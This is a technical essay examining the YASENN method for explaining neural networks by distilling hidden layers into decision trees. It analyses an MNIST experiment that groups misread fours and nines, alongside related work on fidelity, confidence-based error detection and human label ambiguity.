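
The other argument for logits is that trees fitted to probabilities would have to imitate the exponential function in softmax, which takes many deep trees. This argument is stronger. Under squared error, probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion are practically equal, but their logits differ by 6.9. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, fitted ordinary regression trees to a network's logits on MNIST and on positions from the game Connect Four. These trees were about 1 to 5 percentage points more accurate than trees of the same depth trained on the labels. This shows that logits are a workable target, but not that they are better than probabilities.

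Training on a network's probabilities can also work with another kind of tree. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used trees in which each node weighs all the pixels and sends an image left or right with some probability. On MNIST, such a tree reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels and 96.76% when trained on a mix of the labels and a network's probabilities. The network itself reached 99.21%.

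Logits also have the drawback that squared error penalizes an error of 1 equally wherever it occurs, though the effect of that error on the probabilities varies greatly. With two classes, reducing the difference between the logits from 10 to 9 lowers the probability of the favoured class only from 0.99995 to 0.99988, while reducing it from 0.5 to −0.5 changes the prediction.

### Describing a group with an inspector

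A code such as [1, 3, 2, 4] means nothing to a reader, and looking up the splits helps little, because most of them compare a hidden activation with a threshold. Zharov and colleagues therefore use the trees only to group images, and they describe each group with a separate tool, the inspector. They treat the network as deterministic, with random elements such as dropout switched off, so any difference between codes must come from a difference between images.

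A self-descriptive inspector looks only at the group itself. It may average the images or pick a typical one.

A contrastive inspector is used to find what distinguishes the group from other images. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels and converts it to a probability that the image belongs to the group. A bright pixel makes membership more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if its weight is negative. The weights form an image the same size as the digit image.

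The description depends on the images chosen for contrast. If an analyst compares crossed sevens with all other digits, the weights will mostly show the general shape of a 7. If the analyst compares them with other sevens, the weights would emphasize the crossbar.

A decision tree can also be the inspector for all groups at once, with the codes as its classes. Zharov, Korzhenkov and Shvechikov (2019), in the Russian patent *Method of Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks*, describe this step as a set of rules that predict the sequence of leaf numbers. With many codes, the tree becomes too large to read.

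The inspector doesn't have to use the same features as the network. For photographs, it could use a list of the objects in the picture instead of pixels, and for bank customers, it could use a few summary figures instead of hundreds of columns.

### A test on points in a plane

The paper's first demonstration uses data with only two features, so the groups can be plotted in two dimensions. Zharov and colleagues drew 7,500 points from four Gaussian distributions, which form round or elongated clouds. The two clouds on the left were one class and the two on the right were the other. They deliberately mislabeled 2% of the points. The network had five hidden layers of two units each. The layer trees had depth one for layers 1 to 3 and depth two for layers 4 and 5. Under the paper's definition, the raw input should also have a tree, but the paper gives no depth for one.

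The regions were smallest along the decision boundary, where the logits change fastest and the trees gain most from splitting. Some codes covered several separate regions of the plane. This can happen because a hidden activation is a nonlinear function of the inputs, so a single threshold on it may select two distant areas. Images that share a code may therefore be of different kinds, and averaging them could blend two shapes.

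The trees imitated the network worst in the centre and the bottom-left corner, where there were few points. Squared error adds up over all points, so fitting a sparse area better reduces the total only slightly. Zharov and colleagues recommend refitting the trees on such an area alone, which they call adaptive explanation. For the same reason, it makes sense to fit misclassified images separately, since they make up only about 2% of MNIST.

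### A test on sevens

In another demonstration, Zharov and colleagues fitted the trees only to digits that the network classified as 7. Each tree had depth two, and each leaf had to contain at least 2% of these images. Four such trees allow up to 256 codes. The paper shows three codes that each have a high probability of 7 and at least a hundred images. The average images for these codes are sevens of visibly different shapes.

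A logistic regression then learned to distinguish each group from all other MNIST images. Its ROC AUC, the measure also used for the X-ray classifiers, was at least 0.996 for all three groups. This is the probability that the regression gives a random image from the group a higher score than a random image from outside it. The paper concludes that the explanation is satisfactory.

The score of 0.996 partly reflects easy comparisons, because nine tenths of MNIST images are not sevens and are easy to tell from a group of sevens. An inspector that recognised sevens perfectly but could not tell one shape of seven from another would still score about 0.95. If other sevens make up a tenth of the contrast images, then even if all the errors involve those sevens, the inspector ranks the group's images above them at least 96% of the time.

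The paper does not state whether the score was measured on images the inspector had not seen. This matters because a regression with 784 weights can separate a hundred training images from others almost perfectly, even if those hundred have nothing in common. The groups also leave out images on which the trees imitated the network badly, so the remaining images may be more alike than the full groups would be.

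### A test on film reviews

The last demonstration uses 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, half of them positive, each represented by about 6,000 word counts. The trees had depths of 1, 1 and 2, so there were 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 possible codes, and all 16 occurred.

Zharov and colleagues picked two codes for which the trees predicted a positive review with near certainty. Each code covered more than 1,000 reviews. The trees and the network agreed on the class of 100% of the reviews with one code and 94% of those with the other. The inspectors were logistic regressions with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, leaving a short list of words. Their ROC AUCs were 0.95 and 0.89.

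The strongest sign of membership in both groups was the absence of the word "bad". Reviews in the first group also contained words of praise, while those in the second mainly lacked negative words. Zharov and colleagues suggest that the network's decisions in the second group may be less trustworthy, because a review without negative words isn't necessarily favourable.

This hypothesis is plausible and could have been settled using the labels, but the paper does not report how often the network was wrong in each group. If the error rate were the same in both, the difference in vocabulary would be real but harmless.

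### Safeguards and their side effects

Zharov and colleagues propose two safeguards against unreliable descriptions. The first is to leave out images with a high distillation error, meaning the trees' prediction is far from the network's. The analyst sets a limit on this error, or removes a fixed share of images such as the worst 5%, and does not explain new images that exceed the limit. The second is to ignore codes with too few images, since a description based on three images may just reflect chance.

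For the distillation error, they recommend comparing probabilities instead of logits, for example with the cross-entropy

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

where $p$ contains the network's probabilities and $q$ the trees'. This measure has an awkward property for anyone who studies errors. It is zero only when the network is certain and the trees agree. If the network gives two classes 0.5 each and the trees match this perfectly, the cross-entropy is still 0.69. If the network gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the trees give 0.90 and 0.10, it is only 0.13, although the match is worse. A limit on cross-entropy therefore tends to remove images that the network places between two classes, however well the trees imitate it. Subtracting $H(p, p)$, the network's own uncertainty, solves the problem. The values then become 0 and 0.07.

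Ignoring rare codes has a similar side effect, because an unusual kind of error may have only a few examples. The paper suggests using unusual codes to flag images for closer inspection. A new image is probably abnormal if no training image had its code, but an abnormal image can also have a common code.

### Too many codes and no rule for tree size

Zharov and colleagues admit two limitations. The first is the number of possible codes, which is the product of the trees' leaf counts. A network with 50 layers and two leaves per tree already allows about $10^{15}$ codes. Most remain empty in practice, but the images can still spread over so many codes that few groups are large enough to describe.

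They suggest using fewer but more powerful splits, such as those in oblique trees, which compare a weighted sum of several activations with a threshold. An analyst could also skip some layers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that ECLAIRE lost little fidelity when it used only some of the hidden layers, though nobody has shown the same for YASENN's groups.

The other limitation is the choice of tree settings, such as depth and minimum leaf size. Larger trees imitate the network better but produce too many groups to inspect. Zharov and colleagues did not search for the best compromise or report how much the groups change with the settings. A group that appears at only one depth is weak evidence of a pattern in the network.

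### TREPAN and other ways to turn networks into rules

YASENN's best-known predecessor is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced in 1996. It builds one tree on the input features and treats the network as a black box that answers queries. Ordinary trees have few examples left for their lower splits. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the way to a node and asking the network to classify them, so that it considers at least 1,000 examples for every split. It always expands the node with the highest value of

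$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

that is, the node where the tree and the network disagree on the largest share of all inputs. Each split can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three are true". With at most 15 internal nodes, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of the test examples in four tasks, among them diagnosing heart disease and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes.

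A TREPAN tree can be read directly as an explanation because every condition refers to an input feature. YASENN's trees are not readable, but they contain information about the hidden layers, and two images with the same prediction can receive different codes. TREPAN also has a weakness with images because it samples each feature of an artificial input separately, and pixels sampled this way look like noise instead of digits.

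### How faithful later trees have been

Later work has made the trade-off between faithfulness and readability clearer. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) convert a network into a tree with the same outputs, up to rounding. But each split uses a weighted sum of many inputs, so the tree is hard to read. Memory use also grows quickly: they estimate 31 to 630 gigabytes for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, and they expect difficulties with image tasks. For comparison, YASENN's small MNIST network has 27,776 hidden activations.

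Ordinary decision trees can closely imitate a network if they are large and have suitable features. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained trees to imitate networks that steer groups of drones. The trees matched the network's action in 97.9% of cases with features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target, and in 78.2% with the raw observations. At depth 15, each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes, so a person can follow a single decision through it but can't understand the whole tree.

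Deeper networks are harder to imitate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted simple models to networks near individual inputs. Ordinary trees stopped improving or got worse once the network had two or three layers. The paper attributes this to splitting on one feature at a time, which produces box-shaped regions that fit curved boundaries badly. YASENN avoids part of this problem because a threshold on a hidden activation can follow a curved boundary in the space of images.

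All the fidelity figures for approximate trees come from a finite sample. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this empirical fidelity from functional equivalence, where student and teacher agree on every possible input. YASENN offers only empirical fidelity, and its paper gives no overall fidelity figure for the MNIST demonstrations.

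Even a student with high fidelity to a network may miss what makes the network better than a simple model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to its predictions. The linear model reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's output but explained only 67% of the variation in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the data.

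A student may match the network on most images but miss its errors, which are the subject of error analysis. For example, a student that gave every MNIST digit its true label would agree with a 98.1% accurate network on 98.1% of the images but reproduce none of its mistakes. An analyst has to measure fidelity separately on the misclassified images to find out whether the student has learned the network's errors.

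## Fitting the trees only to misclassified images: the fours and nines

Zharov and colleagues also applied adaptive explanation, which refits the trees on part of the data, to the errors of their MNIST network. They fitted the trees only to misclassified digits, and one of the resulting groups contained fours and nines that the network had mistaken for each other.

### The network and its four trees

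The classifier was the same small network as in the test on sevens, with three convolutional layers of 16 channels and a final linear layer. It had 82,250 trainable parameters, 94% of them in the linear layer. After five passes through the training images, it classified 98.1% of the test images correctly.

That is a modest result for a convolutional network. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Nouri, 2025) reports 98.54% with no trained convolutional layers, using only the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness as input. More training might therefore have removed some of the errors that Zharov and colleagues later grouped.

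Zharov and colleagues fitted one tree of depth one to the pixels and one tree of depth two to each of the three convolutional layers. This allows at most 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 128 codes. If the error set were the 190 or so test errors, 128 codes would leave fewer than 1.5 images per code, too few to describe. The trees therefore needed another limit on their growth, for which the researchers used a minimum impurity decrease of 1 for the pixel tree and 0.9 for the other three.

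### The stopping rule

The documentation page scikit-learn's *sklearn.tree.DecisionTreeRegressor* defines the impurity decrease of a split as

$$\frac{N_t}{N}\left(H - \frac{N_L}{N_t}H_L - \frac{N_R}{N_t}H_R\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the whole fit, $N_t$ the number at the node, and $N_L$ and $N_R$ the numbers that go left and right. $H$, $H_L$ and $H_R$ are the impurities of the node and its two parts. Impurity is again the mean squared distance from the average target, and scikit-learn averages it over the ten logits. A node splits only if the decrease is at least the chosen minimum.

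For the first split in a tree, $N_t$ equals $N$ and the expression simplifies to

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} d_k^2$$

where $p$ is the fraction of images that go left and $d_k$ is the difference between the two parts' average targets for digit $k$. Suppose a split divides the errors into equal halves that differ only in their logits for 4 and 9, with one half higher by $d$ for 4 and lower by $d$ for 9. The decrease is then 0.05 × $d^2$, which reaches 1 when $d$ is about 4.5.

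Further down the tree, the factor $N_t/N$ makes the rule stricter. Splitting a node with a fifth of the images must reduce that node's impurity by 4.5 to achieve a weighted decrease of 0.9. The tree therefore splits a small node only if its images have very different logits.

The rule also limits the total number of splits. Because the trees are linked, every split lowers the same quantity, the mean squared residual per logit. The four trees can make at most ten splits, one in the pixel tree and three in each of the others. Making all ten would lower this quantity by at least 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, which is possible only if the logits of the misclassified images have a typical spread of about 3 or more around their averages. If the mean squared residual started at 5, the trees could make at most five splits, which allows at most 24 codes.

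These thresholds depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling all logits would quadruple every impurity decrease, so an analyst can't copy the value 0.9 to another network and expect trees of similar size.

### Why restricting the fit to errors changes the groups

The effect of leaving out the correct images is easiest to see with a different limit, the minimum leaf size. In the test on sevens, every leaf had to contain at least 2% of the images in the fit. For all 10,000 test images, that would be at least 200 per leaf, which is more than the 190 errors, so every leaf would have to contain some correctly classified images. For the 190 errors alone, 2% is 3.8, which scikit-learn rounds up to 4, so a leaf could hold a handful of similar mistakes. Zharov and colleagues mention no minimum leaf size for the errors-only fit, but their impurity threshold has a similar effect.

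To see this, suppose that 19 of the 190 images in the error set are fours classified as 9 or nines classified as 4. Nouri's results suggest that this is a realistic number. Nouri's network made about 204 errors on 14,000 test images, and about a tenth of them were of this kind, with 10 fours classified as 9 and 10 nines classified as 4.

The table shows how much a group's average logits must differ from those of the remaining images for a tree's first split to isolate the group when the minimum decrease is 0.9. The figures apply to a group that differs by the same amount in each of two logits.

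| Images in the fit | Group to isolate | Difference needed in each logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test images | 1,000 images of one digit | 7.1 |
| 10,000 test images | 19 errors | 49 |
| 190 errors | 19 errors | 7.1 |
| 190 errors | 4 errors | 14.8 |

In a fit to all test images, the 19 errors would need an implausibly large difference of 49 in each logit. In a fit to only the 190 misclassified images, they need 7.1, the same as a whole digit class needs in a fit to the full test set. The two match because the rule depends on a group's share of the fitted images, and 19 of 190 is the same share as 1,000 of 10,000.

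Removing the threshold would not solve the problem for the full test set, because the largest reductions in squared error would still come from separating the ten digits. A single tree needs nine splits to give each digit its own leaf, and the four trees have only ten splits in total. That would leave few splits, if any, for distinguishing unusual shapes within a digit.

The error set contains only images that the network misclassified, so the splits now separate errors from other errors. These images still differ in their predicted classes. A split might, for example, separate images with high logits for 4 and 9 from those with high logits for 3 and 8.

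Fitting the trees only to errors also changes which images share a leaf. A 9 that the network confidently classifies as 4 has logits much like those of an ordinary 4, so in a fit to the full test set it would probably share a leaf with hundreds of correctly classified fours. The errors-only fit excludes those fours, so the 9 can share a leaf with other errors that have a high logit for 4, including images on which the network was undecided.

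An analyst could keep the correct images and give the errors more weight instead. scikit-learn accepts a weight for each image and computes impurity from the weighted totals. A weight of about 52 per error would make the 190 errors count as much as the 9,810 correct images. But the correct images would have half of the total weight, so the trees would still use some splits to tell those digits apart.

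The drawback of fitting the trees only to errors is the small number of images. The tree for the first convolutional layer can split on any of 10,816 activations. With 190 images, each activation allows up to 189 thresholds, so a single split has about two million candidates. Some of them may fit the logits well by chance, so the risk of overfitting is high.

More misclassified images would help. The full version of adaptive explanation samples new data in the region of interest before refitting the trees, but the paper mentions no additional images for this experiment. Collecting more errors would require many labelled digits, since a network with 98.1% accuracy misclassifies only about one in 53.

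### The group and its two printed examples

Zharov and colleagues describe one group as images that look like both a 4 and a 9. They show the average image of the group and two of its members, with the probabilities the network gave them.

| | Label | Probability of 4 | Probability of 9 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread 4 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 9 |
| Misread 9 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4 |

For the misread 4, the network's logit for 9 is only about 0.05 higher than its logit for 4, and the other eight digits together have a probability of 0.14. A slightly different network might have classified this image correctly, leaving it out of the error set. For the misread 9, the logit for 4 is about 4.6 higher than the logit for 9, so the network strongly favoured the wrong digit.

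A confident error can also mean that the label is wrong. *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (2018) looks for misclassified images where the classifier gives the predicted class a high probability and the labelled class a low one, and reports finding previously unknown label errors in MNIST this way. The misread 9 fits this description, but that doesn't show whether people would read it as a 9, a 4 or either.

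The average image is weak evidence on that question, because averaging clear fours with clear nines would also produce a picture that resembles both digits.

The two examples are errors in opposite directions, so a confusion matrix would put them in different cells. They can share a group because the trees never use the true labels, which serve only to select the misclassified images. A group in the errors-only fit therefore contains images that the network processes similarly, whichever of the two digits the writer intended.

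However, "alike" applies only loosely. The trees assign both examples to the same class because they have the same code, but the network assigned one to class 9 and the other to class 4. The trees' class must therefore differ from the network's for at least one of the two members shown.

The stopping rule helps explain why the trees did not separate the misread 4 from the misread 9. The difference between the logits for 4 and 9 changes by about 4.6 from one image to the other, which could come from a change of 2.3 in each logit. If half of the error set resembled the misread 4, half resembled the misread 9, and the halves differed only in these two logits, separating them would decrease the impurity by 0.27, far below the minimum of 0.9. Differences in the other eight logits could add to this decrease.

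For finding patterns, such coarse trees can be an advantage, because finer ones might separate the two images and hide the resemblance between them.

### Why low confidence would not find both

A common way to look for likely errors is to rank images by their highest class probability and inspect those with the lowest values first. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes this probability as the standard score for predicting a classifier's failures. The misread 4, with a highest probability of 0.44, would be near the top of the list, but the misread 9, at 0.98, would be far down among images the network classified correctly.

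Ranking by confidence does catch many errors. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) combined 25 networks to recognise German traffic signs and made 68 errors on 12,569 test images. Rejecting the 1% of images with a confidence below 0.51 reduced the error rate from 0.54% to 0.24%. Reducing the errors to one required rejecting the 6.67% of images with a confidence below 0.94. These limits come from a different classifier and task. Applied here, a limit of 0.51 would catch the misread 4, but even a limit of 0.94 would miss the misread 9.

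Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use the term "unknown unknowns" for errors made with high confidence. In their example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats confidently labels a white dog as a cat. To find such errors, they take the images that the classifier confidently assigns to one chosen class and group them by similar features and confidence. A search among images confidently classified as 4s could find the misread 9, but it would leave out the misread 4, which the network classified as a 9 with low confidence. The analyst would therefore not learn that the two errors may be related.

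The errors-only fit put them in the same group. But it does not replace a confidence ranking, because it needs labels to identify the errors, while a ranking can be used on new images without labels. The errors-only fit is useful later, when an analyst has a list of known errors and wants to know which ones belong together. Reviewing only the least confident errors on that list would miss the misread 9.

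Shin and Kim provide some evidence that hidden layers contain information about confident errors that the highest probability lacks. Their method, CANARY, measures how far an image's activations in the second-to-last layer are from those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, after removing the directions in which the activations vary most. It then combines this distance with the highest probability. In 382 of 385 combinations of network and altered test images, the combined score ranked errors at least as well as the probability alone. The improvement can be small. For two versions of the same network, the AUC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, and the smaller gain was for the version whose probabilities already ranked errors better.

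### What the paper does not report

The account of the errors-only fit is only a few sentences long, and it omits much of what a reader would need to judge the result:

- The source of the errors. The accuracy of 98.1% refers to the test set, but the misclassified images could come from the training set, the test set or both.
- The number of errors. The test set would supply about 190. The same error rate on the 60,000 training images would give 1,140.
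- The size of the group, and how many of its images have the label 4, the label 9 or some other label.
- The number of other groups and what they contained. Zharov and colleagues write of "persistent patterns" in the plural but show only one.
- How closely the trees matched the network on the errors. For the sevens, the paper also gives an AUC for the inspectors, but it gives none here.
- The reason for choosing thresholds of 1 and 0.9, and whether the group also appears with other values.
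- Any repetition with a second network or another set of errors, which the word "persistent" would seem to call for.
- How often the network is right on similar images, without which the group has no known error rate.
- Any comparison with a simpler way of grouping the errors.

Adding together the two confusion-matrix cells for fours classified as 9 and nines classified as 4 is a simple alternative to YASENN for grouping errors. It would put both printed examples in the same group without using trees or activations. Zharov and colleagues argue that no existing method is directly comparable, because YASENN's explanations lie between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole network. That may be true of YASENN as a general explanation tool, but not as a way to group errors.

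*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* had already reported that confusion between fours and nines was the most common source of error in another collection of handwritten digits, and described this as not very surprising. Nouri suggests that networks confuse the two because both digits can have a closed or partly closed upper part, so a small stroke distinguishes them.

The trees would add information if their group differed meaningfully from the combined cells. The group might exclude fours and nines that the network misclassified for another reason, such as a faint stroke, or include a 7 with a nearly closed top that the network processed in the same way as the rest of the group. Listing the group's labels and predictions would be enough to check this.

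The experiment shows that four very small trees, fitted only to errors and without access to the labels, can produce a group that Zharov and colleagues could describe in a few words. The two printed examples show that one group can contain errors in both directions, made with very different levels of confidence. The researchers chose this group from an unknown number of others, so it doesn't show how often fitting trees only to errors produces a recognisable group.

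## What it means for an image to look like two classes

Zharov and colleagues describe their group as images that look like a 4 and a 9 at the same time. This could be a claim about how people see the images, about the network's output, about the labels, or about the group as a whole. The table lists five meanings, a test for each, and the results for the two printed digits.

| Meaning | Test | Misread 4 | Misread 9 |
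|---|---|---|---|
| People disagree about the image | Show it to several people without its label and count their answers | Unknown | Unknown |
| The network splits its probability | Check whether two classes have similar probabilities and the rest have little | Yes: 0.44 for 9, 0.42 for 4 | No |
| The network is confident and wrong | Check whether a class other than the label has a probability near 1 | No | Yes: 0.98 for 4 |
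| The recorded label is wrong | Trace the label's origin, or check whether new readers agree on a different digit | Unknown | Unknown |
| The group mixes clear fours with clear nines | Have people read every member separately | Unknown | Unknown |

The published probabilities are enough to fill in only the two rows about the network, where the two digits give opposite results. If the description fits both images, it must describe how they look to people. Zharov and colleagues report only their own impression and no test with readers, and they already knew that the network had misclassified these digits.

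An image can look like two classes in several of these senses at once. People might well disagree about the misread 9, whatever the network's confidence. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines ambiguity separately from the network's confidence. It calls an image $x$ truly ambiguous if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for more than one class $c$, where $P$ is the real probability that such an image belongs to the class, not a network's estimate of it. Taken literally, a chance of one in a million would be enough, so any practical test needs a threshold.

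### Asking people

Testing for disagreement takes more than a handful of readers. Suppose one person in ten would read a certain 4 as a 9. Six readers would still all answer 4 about 53% of the time, so a unanimous answer doesn't prove that the image is clear. A single stray answer is also weak evidence that an image is ambiguous. If each reader misreads 2% of clear digits, about 11% of those digits will get at least one wrong answer from six readers. Requiring two readers to name the same second digit reduces these false alarms to below 1%, but it also misses more of the mildly ambiguous images.

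Raters' answers can also depend on the question they are asked. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) collected 10,668 pairs of a photograph and a label, such as "bird" or "lipstick". Participants in a contest had submitted these pairs as likely mistakes by image classifiers. Nineteen raters judged whether each label applied. For 8,326 of the pairs, 14 raters from a separate pool then saw a machine's answer and judged whether it was correct. Parrish and colleagues counted a pair as clear if at least 66% of the raters agreed on yes or no.

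With both tasks combined, 38.5% of the pairs had no such majority. Between the two tasks, 35.8% of re-rated pairs changed category, nearly always into or out of "ambiguous". Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no. For one picture of a flycatcher, 32% of raters accepted the label "bird" in the first task and 93% in the second.

The raters also differed between the tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole change. The contest attracted difficult cases, so the 38.5% figure can't be applied to ordinary photographs. Even so, it would be unwise to call an image ambiguous based on one question put to one group of people.

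### A new reading of 3,045 MNIST digits

The most direct evidence about handwritten digits comes from Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They had 480 annotators from France, Germany and the United States relabel 3,045 MNIST images and label a set of synthetic digits. Each image received about six readings on average. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, so they could accept both 4 and 9 for the same image. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who misread one of three clear control digits.

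The annotators' answers for each image were turned into a soft label, a set of probabilities that replaces the single recorded class. In one version, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5. Each annotator's weights are scaled to add up to 1, then averaged across annotators. Suppose three people choose only the class 4, one chooses only 9, and two answer "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9. Each of the last two contributes 2/3 to 4 and 1/3 to 9, so the soft label is 0.72 for 4 and 0.28 for 9.

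The annotators agreed unanimously on 60.4% of the images. The majority reading differed from the original label on about 3%, or roughly 90 images. On average, 14% of an image's annotators chose "unsure" at least once. The researchers found no notable regional differences, though they had wondered whether people from different countries would read digits such as 1 and 7 differently.

Pavlovic and colleagues chose the images to span a range of difficulty, so these percentages are not rates for all of MNIST. They trained a simple network for five passes and recorded the probability it gave to each image's label after every pass. They drew images from three groups: easy (a steady probability above 0.7), hard (a steady probability below 0.3) and ambiguous (an average probability between 0.3 and 0.7, with large swings). Most MNIST digits are easy, so the overall rate of disagreement is probably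 much lower than the sample's 39.6%.

Some of that 39.6% is also noise. For some images, the annotators gave different answers even though none of them chose "unsure", and the researchers attribute some of these differences to careless answers.

The study shows that networks make more errors on the images that people dispute. A LeNet trained on the original labels correctly classified 93.9% of the unanimous test images, but only 72.5% of the others. If the test set has the same proportion of unanimous images as the whole sample, about a quarter of the network's errors were on digits that every annotator read the same way, so human disagreement can't explain those errors. But the LeNet had only 2,131 training images, and a better-trained network might make a different mix of errors.

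### What the network's probabilities reveal about the image

If networks were uncertain about the same images as people, an analyst could use the network's probabilities instead of asking people. Pavlovic and colleagues measured how closely the two kinds of uncertainty match. For each image, they recorded the share of annotators who were unsure and the network's confidence, defined as the probability it gave the labelled class, averaged over the last five training passes. The table gives the Spearman correlation between these two measures, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean that confidence always falls as human doubt rises.

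| Network | Trained on soft labels | Trained on the majority label alone |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | −0.62 | −0.34 |
| Two hidden layers | −0.71 | −0.36 |
| LeNet | −0.70 | −0.47 |

When networks are trained in the usual way, with one class per image, their predictions correlate only weakly with human doubt. The correlations are stronger with soft labels, partly because those labels already include the annotators' doubts.

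In the same study, the LeNet trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.96 on the MNIST images that people disagreed about, compared with 0.79 for the one trained on soft labels. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the labelled class towards 1 even when people disagree about the image. The network's 0.98 for the misread 9 is therefore weak evidence of whether people would find that digit clear.

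A split probability is also poor evidence that people would disagree. Weiss and colleagues ran a standard classifier on the 10,000 MNIST test images and took the 300 with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the classes. They inspected these by hand and found only 18 that might be ambiguous, with only a few clearly so. The other 282 included malformed images that didn't look like any digit and clear digits that the classifier handled badly. The researchers relied on their own judgement, but the conclusion would hold even if the true number of ambiguous images were much higher than 18. The misread 4 would belong on a list like this, but an analyst couldn't tell from that whether it was ambiguous, malformed or clear.

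The probability also needs to be split mainly between two classes. Xu and colleagues show one digit with probabilities of 0.52 for 5 and 0.44 for 0, and another with 0.52 for 2 and the rest spread over 0, 9, 3 and 8. The highest probability is the same for both, but only the first digit falls between two classes. In their map of a LeNet's predictions, 4 and 9 were the most similar pair. Typical fours and nines lay at the centres of their clusters, and the digits midway between them resembled both and were harder to recognise. This supports the idea that some digits look like both a 4 and a 9 to people and networks alike, although the evidence is only a few printed examples.

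### Wrong labels and unreadable handwriting

An MNIST label records which digit the writer meant. It can fail to match the image in two ways. Somebody may have recorded the wrong digit, or the writer may have drawn a digit that other people read as a different one. Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of a digit intended as a 7 that most observers see as a 1.

New readers can't distinguish these cases because they see only the shape, so a changed majority doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The right label depends on the purpose. A bank needs the amount the customer meant, while a study of human vision needs the majority reading.

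In practice, the test for a wrong label overlaps with the test for disagreement. Every network in the study had exactly the same accuracy on the unanimous test images under the original and new labels, which suggests that the new majority label differed from the original only on images where the annotators were divided. Relabelling also removed few errors. On the disputed images, the LeNet trained on the original labels scored 72.5% against those labels and 73.9% against the new majority labels.

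### Why the average image proves nothing about its members

The average image of the YASENN group resembles both digits, but so would the average of clear fours and clear nines. If a group has $n_4$ fours with average image $\bar{x}_4$ and $n_9$ nines with average image $\bar{x}_9$, the average of the whole group is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{n_4\,\bar{x}_4 + n_9\,\bar{x}_9}{n_4 + n_9}$$

The average of a group of digits can look like a mix of a 4 and a 9 even when every digit in the group is clear. At the top of the digit, a 9 has a stroke and an open 4 has a gap. If a pixel there has brightness 1 on a stroke and 0 on the background, its average over five clear fours and five clear nines is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 over ten doubtful digits that each have a faint stroke there, with brightness 0.5. Both averages show the same grey bar across the top of a 4.

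The standard deviation of the pixel separates the two groups, since it is 0.5 in the mixed group and 0 in the doubtful one. In real handwriting, strokes in slightly different positions also raise the standard deviation, so looking at the individual images is safer.

Other averages have the same flaw. If everyone reads half the group as 4 and the other half as 9, the group's votes split evenly even though everyone agreed on every image. The average probabilities for the two printed digits are 0.70 for 4 and 0.225 for 9, which match neither digit's own probabilities. To find out whether a group contains two-class images, an analyst has to measure agreement on each image before counting the disputed ones.

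### Synthetic ambiguous digits

Because naturally ambiguous digits are scarce, researchers have tried to make them. One widely used collection, Ambiguous-MNIST, comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and turns such a list back into an image. The collection's creators mixed the lists for two different digits, generated an image from the mixture, and used a digit classifier to assign the label probabilities.

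Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to identify the digit in 2,484 of these images, again chosen to span a range of difficulty. The annotators were unanimous on only 19.5%, so the images did confuse people. But the majority's answer differed from the classifier's most probable synthetic label on about 33% of the images, compared with about 3% for the real digits.

Networks trained on the synthetic labels learned the classifier's version of ambiguity. On the disputed test images, a LeNet matched 88% of the synthetic labels but only 56% of the human majority readings, and its confidence was almost uncorrelated with human doubt. Anyone who tested a grouping method on these images would need to know whether the method had found images that are ambiguous to the classifier or to people.

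Weiss and colleagues had already criticised the collection because 37% of its labels give all the probability to one class. They built their own by training a separate autoencoder for each pair of digits and sampling between the two clusters it learned. Pavlovic and colleagues also looked at that collection but decided against using it, because most of its images seemed to them to combine about half the pixels of one digit with half of another's, unlike anything a person would write. A blend of a 4 and a 9, whether made by averaging or by a generator, thus differs from a badly written 4.

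### The stroke that separates a 4 from a 9

Another way to examine a doubtful digit is to change it until the network classifies it differently, which produces a counterfactual image. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents Mirror-CFE, a method that produces a gradual transition from one class to another.

The method works on the activations just before the classifier's final layer, where the border between 4 and 9 is flat. It moves the image's activations in a straight line towards their reflection across the border, and a second network, the generator, turns each point on the way into a picture. The number $k$ is the fraction of this path covered. If the original class starts with a lead of $g$ in logits, its lead at step $k$ is $(1 - 2k)\,g$, which is zero at the border ($k = 0.5$) and fully reversed at the reflection ($k = 1$).

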